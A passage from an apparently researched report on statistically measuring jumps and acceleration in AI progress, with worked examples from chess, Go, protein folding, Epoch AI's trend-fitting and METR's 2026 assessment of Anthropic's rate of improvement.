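Whether a result departed from its trend is an easier question than how many years ahead it was, because answering it doesn't require dividing by the rate. The analyst needs a prediction interval, the range in which the next result should fall 95% of the time if the trend continues:

forecast ± multiplier × s × √(1 + 1/n + (new date − average date)² ÷ D)

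The 1 under the square root represents the ordinary scatter of a single new result. The other two terms represent the uncertainty in the line's height and slope. The slope term grows as the new date gets further from the earlier data.

The five results give a forecast of 21.0% for the sixth year. The trend line probably lies between 19.3% and 22.7% that year, and the next result should lie between 18.6% and 23.4%. The new system's 14% is far below that range.

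With the last four results, the prediction interval widens to between 16.7% and 25.3%. The new system's result is still clearly outside it, but the jump could be from 2.0 to 14.4 years. Four results are therefore much better evidence that progress departed from its trend than of the jump's size in years. With three results, the interval runs from 1.7% to 39.6%, and even the evidence for a departure is weak, because a miss at least as large as the new system's would occur about one time in seven if the trend had not changed.

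In his university course notes, *STAT 520*, Hitchcock describes a shorter calculation that adds and subtracts 1.96 times the scatter alone. He warns that it would be correct only if the analyst knew the trend's parameters exactly. In the five-result example, it gives a range of 20.0% to 22.0%, less than half the width of the full interval.

Ordinary scatter also affects the measured size of the jump, since part of the new system's gain may be luck. Including this scatter widens Fieller's interval only slightly, from 2.3–6.7 years to 2.1–6.9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the trend line.

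All of this assumes the analyst chose the benchmark before seeing the new result. Someone who checks 40 benchmarks should expect about two new results to fall outside their 95% intervals by chance, one of them better than its interval.

### If progress is a random walk

A line of best fit treats each deviation from the trend as temporary. If one year's best system is unusually good, the forecast for the next year is still on the line. The main alternative is a random walk with drift, in which each year's level is last year's level plus an average step and a random shock. Each shock carries forward into the levels of all later years. *Introduction to Forecasting*, a textbook chapter, describes both methods as useful when a series has a linear trend, so a linear trend isn't a reason to prefer either.

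Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied the random walk to the logarithms of the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and solar panels. They estimated the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes, which requires m + 1 results. This average depends only on the first and last of those results, so it is the same rate that AI Impacts uses. AI Impacts' formula therefore gives the same forecast as a random walk with this drift, and the random walk gives the natural estimate of the forecast's error.

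If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, the squared error of a forecast t years ahead is on average:

K² × (t + t² ÷ m)

The first term is the effect of shocks that haven't happened yet, which accumulate from year to year. It would remain even with an infinitely long history. The second term is the effect of error in the estimated drift, which is typically off by K ÷ √m a year. That error is multiplied by the number of years ahead. The table gives the square root of the whole expression, in multiples of K.

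| Past steps (m) | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

The length of the history has little effect on the error in a forecast for next year but a large effect on the error ten years out. The two sources of error are equal when the forecast horizon equals the length of the history (t = m). At longer horizons, the error in the drift dominates. A jump of several years measured from a short history falls in this range, because its size depends on when the old trend would have reached the new score.

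The table also assumes that the analyst knows K. One past step gives no estimate of K, because a single step can't differ from its own average. Two steps give an estimate, but the 95% multiplier is 12.7, and the 95% range even one year ahead is plus or minus 15.6 times the estimated K. That range falls to 3.0 times the estimated K with five steps and 2.1 times with 20. An analyst could instead use a value of K from other benchmarks, but this requires assuming that they are similarly noisy.

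In the invented series, the error fell by 2, 1, 3 and 1 points, an average of 1.75, with an estimated K of 0.96. The forecast for the sixth year is 21.25%, with a 95% range of 17.8% to 24.7%, so the new system is outside the range under this model too. But the 95% interval for the yearly fall is 0.23 to 3.27 points, so the estimated jump of 4.1 years has a range of 1.7 to 39 years.

The line of best fit gave an upper limit of 6.0 years from the same five results. It is more precise because it also uses the middle results, which add nothing to the estimate of a random walk's drift. More results from the same five years would improve the estimate of K, but only a longer history would improve the estimate of the drift. A dozen model releases in one year would therefore help much less than they appear to.

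Both models probably describe part of what happens on a benchmark. A new training method stays available to later developers, so its effect lasts, while a lucky match between a model and the questions doesn't help the next model. A handful of results can't show which effect is larger. The steps in the invented series alternate between large and small, as they often would if results scattered around a fixed line, but four steps are weak evidence. Farmer and Lafond's series often had 15 or 20 points, and most were still much too short for the usual tests of whether shocks last.

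Farmer and Lafond could compare forecasts across all their technologies, though. The random walk was more accurate on average than a regression line, especially a few years ahead. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on five steps. Squared errors grew with t much as the formula predicts but were about twice as large, so a typical error was around 40% larger than predicted. They attribute the difference to correlated shocks, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. When they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well.

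Their errors also shrank as m rose to 16, which supports using a long window when nothing suggests the rate has changed. However, the sample was favourable, because they started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved by a statistically significant amount. Costs also have no equivalent of the 100% ceiling on a benchmark score.

The errors don't seem to come mainly from using time to predict progress. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared these time-based forecasts with ones based on how much of a product the industry had made. In the vast majority of cases, both forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

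Among the fast-improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, a typical yearly shock was about 80% as large as the average year's progress. If an AI benchmark were equally noisy, an analyst would need about six yearly results before the 95% interval for its rate typically excluded zero. Few benchmarks have that many, so a random-walk analysis would often give no upper limit on the jump.

### Errors in the scores themselves

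Published scores often come with their own intervals. Adding these to the intervals above would count random errors in the earlier scores twice, because those errors already contribute to the scatter around the trend. The published intervals are more useful when the history is too short to estimate the scatter, since they give a minimum for it. They also show how uncertain the new gain is.

Epoch AI gives o1-mini's score a 90% interval of 132.97 to 138.02, so its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was between 3.0 and 8.0 points. The jump is then 0.8 to 2.4 years at the rate since GPT-4, but between 11 days and just under six months at the rate since Claude 3 Opus. The two ranges don't overlap, so the choice of window matters more than the error in o1-mini's score.

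Score errors matter more for small jumps. GPT-5.5 Pro set an ECI record of 161.71 in April 2026, seven weeks after the previous record. The score's 90% interval extends about three points in each direction, which is two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. A jump equal to a month or two of progress would be hard to distinguish from measurement error. Combining the separate intervals of two models can overstate the uncertainty in the jump, because errors that affect both scores equally cancel in the difference between them.

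The intervals for time horizons are even wider. Against a trend that doubles every 131 days, Claude Opus 4.6 was 2.9 months ahead by the best estimate, but the limits of METR's 95% interval correspond to two months behind and more than 13 months ahead.

Adding tasks would narrow the interval, but running the same tasks more often would not help much. METR runs a model six times on each task, and the runs tend to end the same way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third and failed in every run on another third. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Counting every run as separate evidence would therefore make the interval too narrow.

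### Errors that the intervals don't cover

Every interval in this section assumes that the analyst has chosen the right scale and shape for the trend. A straight line through the five raw errors in the invented series, which assumes that error falls by a constant number of points, gives a jump of 4.0 years, with a 95% range from 2.9 to 6.0. A line through the logarithms of the same results, which assumes that error falls by a constant percentage, gives 6.2 years, with a range from 4.6 to 9.4. Each estimate lies outside the other's range. Both lines account for about 97% of the variation in the earlier results, so the fit is no basis for choosing between them.

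The same thing happens with real time horizons. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. When Nguyen and Fithian replaced that line with a flexible curve, some estimates for models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

Faults in the data can be just as hard to see. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) audited the records used to forecast AI milestones. It found that new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the same scale, testing procedures changed, and repeated observations depended heavily on a few sources. Errors that many results share don't appear as scatter, so the interval can be narrow and centred on the wrong rate.

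Suppose the organisers of the invented benchmark relaxed its marking rules in the fourth year, which lowered every error rate from then on by two points. Under the old rules, the error rates would have been 30%, 28%, 27%, 26% and 25%, followed by 16% for the new system. The new system's gain is still 9 points, but the earlier error rates fall by 1.2 points a year instead of 1.8. The jump becomes 6.5 years, which is above the upper limit of 6.0 that the analyst would have calculated from the published scores.

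## Do the jumps in chess, Go and protein folding hold up under other ways of drawing the trend?

Chess programs have one of the longest rating histories in AI. The Swedish Chess Computer Association ran games between programs and published their Elo ratings from 1984 to 2023. Go programs have a much patchier record, made up mostly of games against people under varying conditions. Protein structure prediction has a well-run contest, CASP, but only one result every two years.

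### Chess: two sizes for the same jump

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) treats the best program's Swedish Elo rating as rising in a straight line from 1984 to 2018. It finds no jump of ten years or more, but notes a four-year jump in 2008 because progress was otherwise regular. AI Impacts' page about the likelihood of jumps uses the same ratings but puts the jump in 2007, at "a bit over five years".

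The two figures differ because only the smaller one subtracts the year that passed. The highest program rating rose from 2935 points at the end of 2007 to 3238 at the end of 2008, a gain of 303. In 1984 it was 1631, so the average gain up to 2007 was 56.7 points a year. At that rate, 303 points is 5.3 years of progress, or 4.3 after subtracting the year. The page with the larger figure defines a jump as the years of past progress needed for the same improvement.

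The two dates probably mark the start and end of the same step. The association published the list with the new leader, Deep Rybka 3, in September 2008, so 2008 is the better date.

The choice of window matters more than this difference in definitions. The table applies the formula with several starting years, always ending in 2007.

| First year of the window | Prior rate (points a year) | Jump size (years) |
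|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 56.7 | 4.3 |
| 1985 | 50.4 | 5.0 |
| 1990 | 46.9 | 5.5 |
| 2000 | 46.9 | 5.5 |
| 2002 | 35.2 | 7.6 |
| 2005 | 63.5 | 3.8 |
| 2006 | 33.0 | 8.2 |

The table includes the smallest and largest jumps across all starting years. Every window that starts before 1999 gives a jump of between 4.3 and 5.5 years. Only the short windows give very different results, and even a trend drawn through two results gives a jump below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

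The history is also long enough to check whether the result was unusual. A line of best fit through the 23 results from 1984 to 2007 is typically off by 44 points, less than a year's progress. It forecasts a rating of 3026 for the end of 2008, with a 95% prediction interval from 2926 to 3125. The actual rating was far above that range and 4.0 years ahead of the line.

But part of the gain came from faster computers. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the association changed its test hardware in 2008, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. Two other rating lists also rose sharply at about that time without changing their hardware, so Grace concluded that the new hardware and the new program both produced large gains.

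Without the 120 points from new hardware, the 2008 rating would have been 3118, just inside the prediction interval. But a fair comparison also has to remove earlier hardware upgrades from the trend. The leading programs had run on the same type of processor since 2001, so the rate from 2001 to 2007, 38 points a year, mostly reflects better software. The remaining 183 points equal 4.9 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the one year that passed leaves a software jump of 3.9 years.

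An analyst who wants to include hardware gains could compare 2001 and 2008, since the association had recently upgraded its machines in both years. The leader's rating rose 529 points between them. At the 1984–2001 rate of 63 points a year, that is 8.3 years of progress in seven, a jump of only 1.3 years. Seven years of hardware progress had entered the ratings all at once when the association upgraded.

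The leader's rating rose only from 3238 in 2008 to 3241 in 2013, which also makes the jump look less important. The old trend line would have reached 3238 at the end of 2012, so the jump's four-year lead over the trend was gone by then.

Fitting the trend only to that flat stretch could make the jump look much larger. A trend started in 2008 would show progress of 0.6 points a year up to 2013. The 2014 leader gained 54 points, which would put it 89 years ahead. On the trend since 1984, the same gain was almost exactly one year's progress.

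### Go: a decade ahead of what?

In October 2015, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui five games to none. When DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that it was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, and attributed the observation to DeepMind's paper.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the win as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". That claim is about people's expectations, which can be wrong even when progress follows its trend exactly.

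People also disagreed about what to expect. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, pointed out soon after the announcement that Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had thought the milestone was a decade away. But Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing AI, had told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go within four years.

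Brundage estimated that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule. He based this on the highest ranks that programs had reached on KGS, a website where they play people, but he had not worked through forecasts from different dates. Yudkowsky cited no ratings apart from the paper's results.

The early Go data are poor. In the 2013 report, Grace estimates that programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a free move the weaker player receives at the start, and one amateur rank is worth roughly one stone. But David Fotland, who wrote another strong program, warned Grace's readers that pre-KGS ratings were unreliable because programs seldom played in human tournaments. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) can say only that programs passed beginner level some time before 1987.

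The existing records show uneven progress. In a series of prize matches against strong young players, the handicap that Go programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but didn't fall at all during another three-year period. Against a trend of one stone a year, the four-stone improvement was itself a jump of three years.

### Where the Go trend starts

The website computer-go.info lists public matches between people and leading programs, with the handicaps. These matches can give a rough trend if the handicaps are converted to ranks. The site's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats a top (9 dan) professional as equal to an amateur 9 dan. It counts each professional rank below that as a third of a stone weaker, and a four-stone handicap as worth three and a half stones.

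On that scale, a program that beats a 9-dan professional with a four-stone handicap has shown a strength of about 5.5 dan. Zen did so in March 2012, and DolBaram did no better in March 2015. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 without a handicap. That puts it at 9 dan or above, at least 3.5 stones ahead of DolBaram's result a year earlier.

The table measures this gain against trends that all end with DolBaram's win but start at different dates.

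| Start of the trend | Strength at the start | Stones a year | Trend reaches 9 dan | Jump size of AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987, if programs were then at the lowest human rank | 30 kyu | 1.2 | early 2018 | 1.9 years |
| End of 1997 | between 5 and 6 kyu | 0.58 | spring 2021 | 5.1 years |
| July 2010 | 1.8 dan | 0.79 | August 2019 | 3.5 years |
| March 2012 | 5.5 dan | 0 | never | no upper limit |

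Kyu ranks are below dan ranks, and their numbers fall as players improve, so 30 kyu is the weakest. The jump in the first row is too small, because programs were already better than beginners by 1987 and so improved more slowly than the rate used in that row.

Pascutto's *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* describes progress as very slow until 2006, when a new search method, Monte Carlo tree search, set off much faster improvement. A trend that includes the 1990s averages progress before and after that change, which is a good reason to prefer the July 2010 start to the older ones. The 2010 start gives a jump of 3.5 years, which fits Brundage's "a few years".

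AlphaGo looks even less impressive against a trend drawn in 2012. Between July 2010 and March 2012, programs gained 2.2 stones a year. At that pace, they would have reached 9 dan in October 2013, so AlphaGo was 2.4 years behind the trend. Yamashita's 2011 forecast probably gave too early a date for the same reason.

The apparent standstill after 2012 is the strongest support for a much larger jump, but it depends on which games count. From 2010 onwards, the table uses only wins against professionals, so it omits a game from March 2014 in which Zen beat an amateur with an estimated rank of 6 dan without a handicap. If the trend runs from Zen's 2012 win to that game, programs gained a quarter of a stone a year, and the jump against Lee is ten years instead of having no upper limit.

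The other starting points are no more certain. Most of them come from a single game, and a win at one handicap doesn't show whether the program could have won with fewer stones. Ranks from different sources also disagree. In August 2010, *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs! (2010)* reported a version of Zen at 3 dan, more than a stone above the 1.8 dan from the July matches. Starting the trend from 3 dan instead raises the jump from 3.5 to 5.4 years.

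AlphaGo's games against other programs suggest a larger gain. In tests by Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo on a single machine gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones and still won 77% of the games. They equate a 79% winning rate with about one rank, so AlphaGo was between four and five stones stronger than Crazy Stone. The version that ran on many machines beat the single-machine version 77% of the time, which adds almost another stone.

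The total is between 5.3 and 5.8 stones, or five to six years of progress at Grace's rate of one stone a year and nine to ten years at the rate since 1997. Both estimates still include the time since the release of the version of Crazy Stone that AlphaGo played, which should be subtracted. These games allowed about five seconds a move, and a lead over other programs may not carry over fully to games against people.

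So a decade isn't an absurd estimate, but an analyst has to choose slow trends to get it. ARK Invest's *Three Takeaways from AlphaGo Beating Lee Sedol* (2016) found a gap of about ten years by extrapolating past improvement, but it estimated when Go programs would become comparable to chess programs, which were already far better than any person. That is a higher level than beating Lee required, so the trend takes longer to reach it.

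Differences in resources complicate all these comparisons. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people and 1,202 processors for the Fan Hui match, while individuals, pairs or university groups wrote most earlier programs.

### Protein folding: one good contest or ten slow years

CASP uses proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Its main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of a predicted shape lies close to the real one. For the hardest proteins, which have no known relative to copy from, the best scores were about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached a median of 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87.0 in 2020.

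After the 2018 contest, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold had made about two contests' worth of progress in one. That is four years of progress in two, or a jump of two years.

The estimate for protein folding depends on which past contests are treated as normal. Scores for the hardest proteins had barely risen in the decade before 2016. If the best score was about 40 in both 2006 and 2016, the prior rate is zero, and AlphaFold's jump, measured in years of earlier progress, has no upper limit. But the methods behind the scores had improved by 2016. When the best programs predicted that two parts of a protein touch, they were right 27% of the time in 2014, 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. On that measure, the 2018 gain was only 0.3 years ahead of a linear trend, and academic groups achieved it without DeepMind.

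AlphaFold's lead over its rivals was also much smaller than its gain over 2016. The next-best team had a median of 52.5 on the hardest proteins in 2018, so about two thirds of the 18.9-point rise would have happened without DeepMind.

AlphaFold 2's jump looks small because the prior trend includes the first AlphaFold. The best score rose by 18.9 points between 2016 and 2018 and by 28.1 points between 2018 and 2020. On a linear trend through the 2016 and 2018 scores, the second gain would have taken three years instead of two, so the jump size is one year.

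Leaving out DeepMind's 2018 entry increases the jump considerably, to 3.5 years. The trend then runs from 40 to 52.5, or 6.25 points a year, and AlphaFold 2 is 34.5 points above the trend's last result. Leaving the entry out makes sense for measuring what DeepMind added to the field, but not for measuring how far AlphaFold 2 exceeded the best earlier system.

Starting the trend in 2006 changes the size of AlphaFold 2's jump much more. If the best score was about 40 then, the average rate up to 2018 was 1.6 points a year, and AlphaFold 2 was about 16 years ahead of the trend. That window is a poor guide to the pace in 2018 because it averages a decade of near-stagnation with one contest with a large gain. A short window has the opposite weakness, because it counts AlphaFold's first success as normal progress.

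CASP also chooses new proteins each time, so even accurate scores aren't fully comparable between rounds. Suppose the hardest proteins in 2016 were more difficult than those in 2018, and this lowered the best 2016 score by five points. With equally difficult proteins, the rise before AlphaFold 2 would have been 13.9 points instead of 18.9, and AlphaFold 2's jump would double from one year ahead of the trend to two.

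The next table gives the smallest and largest jumps from the calculations above. The last column compares them with AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial jump.

| Case | Earlier points | Range of jump sizes | Does the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 2008 | 23 year-end ratings | 1.3 to 8.2 years | No, always below ten years |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Many matches, but only a few that set the trend | 2.4 years late to no upper limit | Yes |
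| AlphaFold, 2018 | 6 contests since 2006 | 0.3 years on contact predictions, 2 years to no upper limit on the main score | Yes |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 7 contests since 2006 | 1 to 16 years | Yes |

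## Has AI progress sped up since 2024, and how far does the answer depend on the analyst?

A result above the trend line can reflect either a one-off jump or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. After a one-off jump, progress returns to its old rate from a higher level, so later results stay about the same distance above the old trend line, whereas after a lasting increase that distance keeps growing. Forecasts depend heavily on which has happened, but the first few results afterwards often fit both.

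Suppose scores had been rising by 10 points a year, and a new model scores 5 points above that trend. Either scores just jumped by 5 points, or the rate doubled to 20 points a year six months ago. Both explanations fit the new model's score exactly. Their predictions differ by only 1.7 points after two more months, and by 5 points after six.

Ordinary scatter easily hides differences that small. If results typically miss their trend by 2 points and four models are released evenly over six months, the 95% interval for the new rate is about ±10.5 points a year, even if the analyst already knows the size of the scatter. That is too wide to distinguish a rate of 10 from 20. Releasing eight models in the same six months would narrow the interval by only about a fifth, while spreading four models over a full year would halve it.

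### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for a change in the rate of progress on four metrics. Two were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The other two were indexes that Epoch AI built using much the same statistical model as the ECI, one from results on several sets of mathematics problems and the other from results on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric.

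| Curve | Assumption about progress |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | The rate never changes |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning models and other models follow separate straight lines |
| Piecewise line | The rate changes at one breakpoint, if the data favour having one |
| Log-augmented line | The rate rises, but only with the logarithm of time |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
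| Power law | Progress is proportional to a power of time greater than 1 |
| Exponential | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | The metric reaches infinity at a finite date |

Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One series kept only models that set a record on release, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the records to give a value for every day. One used the best score so far, and the other rose in a straight line from each record to the next, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress.

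Epoch AI compared the curves by fitting them to the early part of each series and measuring how well they predicted later results, so a flexible curve did not score better just for fitting noise. It then added one more observation to the early part and repeated the test. For the ECI, the first early part ended in June 2024. Epoch AI measured errors over several periods, but decided in advance to rely mainly on predictions for the following six months.

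Epoch AI then checked whether the winning curve had won only because of a single model. It reran the comparison, leaving out one observation at a time or, for the daily series, one block of 10% of the days at a time. It counted any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these reruns among the best-performing curves. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

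Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of the four metrics, and this held under all four ways of preparing the data. Across those three metrics, the best predictions came from fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models. In that fit, reasoning models start from a higher level and then improve two to three times as fast, so the change was both a one-off jump and a lasting increase in the rate of progress. But several other accelerating curves did well on individual metrics, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

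A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML V2. The benchmark's short history before reasoning models makes a change in trend hard to detect, but Epoch AI also suggests that the change may have been smaller there. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not recently trained their models for those conditions. The three metrics that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

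The study's agreement looks stronger than it is. Three of the four data series come from the same records, so they were likely to give similar answers. Also, although each test fitted the curves without the later scores, Epoch AI chose which curves to test in 2026, when analysts already knew that scores had risen quickly after the first reasoning models. An analyst in June 2024 would not have thought of a reasoning split.

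### How long the change took to show

In an update with data from September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate at 14 ECI points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 for record-setting non-reasoning models. When o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, equal to about nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

The table extends the older line at its fitted rate of 6.4 points a year and gives the distance of later records above it.

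| Record | Date | ECI | Points above the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.64 | 4.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.67 | 8.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.06 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.00 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.29 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.07 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.71 | 18.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.48 | 18.8 |

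From April to October 2025 the gap stayed between 10 and 12 points. In October an analyst could reasonably have concluded that reasoning models had brought a one-off jump of about 11 points, and that progress had gone back to its old rate. By the following April the gap had grown by another 8 points, which a single jump can't explain.

Two jumps could explain the apparent speedup, and there are too few records to rule that out. But the difference between separate jumps and a faster trend matters less the more jumps there are. If a field jumps by 8 points every year, its rate of progress is 8 points a year higher than it would be without the jumps.

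The doubling time of time horizons is shorter when measured over windows that start later, which suggests a lasting speed-up. But the post *METR Time Horizons* notes that when the measure is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, progress appears to stagnate after GPT-4, then speed up sharply, then return to its earlier slope after o3.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In 2026 the debate shifted to a possible second acceleration at a single company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work.

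METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to a profile of Epoch AI, AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few models and benchmarks link the two datasets, so AECI scores cannot be compared directly with public ECI scores.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the figures in the next table. Each one compares the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The last column converts this ratio into the size of the jump after one year at the new rate. At 1.9 times the old rate, for example, one year brings as much progress as 1.9 years did before, which is 0.9 years ahead of trend.

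| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period | Jump size after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 0.9 years |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 0.5 to 1.8 years |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 0.1 to 1.9 years |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 0.4 years |

The 95% interval excludes a speed-up as small as 1.1 times, but a different analysis of the benchmarks gives a speed-up that small. So at the lower end, the analyst's choices add more uncertainty than the noise does. METR allows for this in its overall judgment that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

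METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is a correction rather than progress. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Their scores would then be a poor measure of how fast abilities were improving, and the figure for Anthropic alone might be more accurate.

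Public scores also give a smaller speed-up for the field as a whole. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, the ECI record rose by 14.8 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 18.2 points a year, or 1.2 times as fast. But the speed-up disappears if the later window is extended to 1 September, when Fable 5 still held the record, because the later rate falls to 13.5 points a year. Ending a window on the day of a new record tends to overstate the recent rate, while ending it just before the next record understates it.

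The evidence METR published is weaker than the evidence its staff saw, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information. METR states that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it lists the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

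Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning. Seeing the missing evidence might not settle the matter either, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025.

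### A single step at Mythos, or a steeper slope?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the main reason for doubting that Anthropic's rate has changed for good. Anthropic calculated that it was 5.8 AECI points above the line through its earlier record models, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the jump was equal to about five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly afterwards, was only 1.0 point above the same line.

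This pattern is consistent with a one-off jump from a larger kind of model. *Over eight months of progress in two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier, larger than the Opus models, and suggests that progress may slow again once computing power returns to its trend.

Public scores for later models are compatible with a step. Anthropic's best score on the ECI rose by 12.9 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September 2025. The table compares the scores of later models with an extension of that trend. The last column shows how far above the extended trend each model would have been if the rate had become 1.9 times as fast after Claude Sonnet 4.5.

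| Model | Date | Points above the earlier trend | Expected at 1.9 times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 4.1 | 9.5 |

The lead did not grow steadily over the first four models, then rose suddenly with Fable 5. But each score has a 90% interval of roughly two or three points in either direction, and Opus models may no longer have been the best Anthropic could build. The comparison is good evidence that the public Opus line had not reached 1.9 times its old rate by the summer, but much weaker evidence about Anthropic's strongest models.

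Those are the models METR relied on. Mowshowitz accepts that one can argue from public models alone for a step at Mythos and no other change. But he thinks the unreleased models in METR's chart rule this out, because they kept moving further from the old trend. Adding the newest of these models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 times, the figure in one of Anthropic's system cards, to 1.9 times.

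*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in the computing power used for training does not account for the acceleration. A second reason for this view is that METR had internal figures on training, which outsiders lack, though Lorica notes that it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart several ways: without trend lines, with public models only, with Opus models only, and with the largest models only. A version with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fit the points quite well. When dprkay delayed the change of slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use it, the new slope was 1.69 times as steep as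 the old one.

dprkay agrees that METR's assessment rebuts a jump with no change of slope. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the recent gain will keep repeating. If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, a slope of 1.9 times and a slope of 1.63 times differ by only 4 points after a whole year. That is not much more than the uncertainty in a single model's public score, so nobody could have told them apart in the few months after Mythos.

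Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public models and scores within 1.7 points of theirs. dprkay takes each pair to be versions of one underlying model, in which case the two unreleased models add little evidence about the slope. METR's statement about computing power may not rule out a jump. dprkay points out that it could mean only that computing power did not start growing faster, which is compatible with one unusually large model.

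In dprkay's chart, the Opus models recently improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points a year of the Mythos models. The two rates can't both last, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suggests that the Opus models may be catching up by learning from Mythos, but thinks this is only part of the explanation. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic's progress has reached about twice its old rate, but only recently, and was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026.

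dprkay also allows that the whole pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected. The newest scores are the least certain ones, because most benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, according to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Different reasonable selections of benchmarks can also make the model look stronger or weaker.

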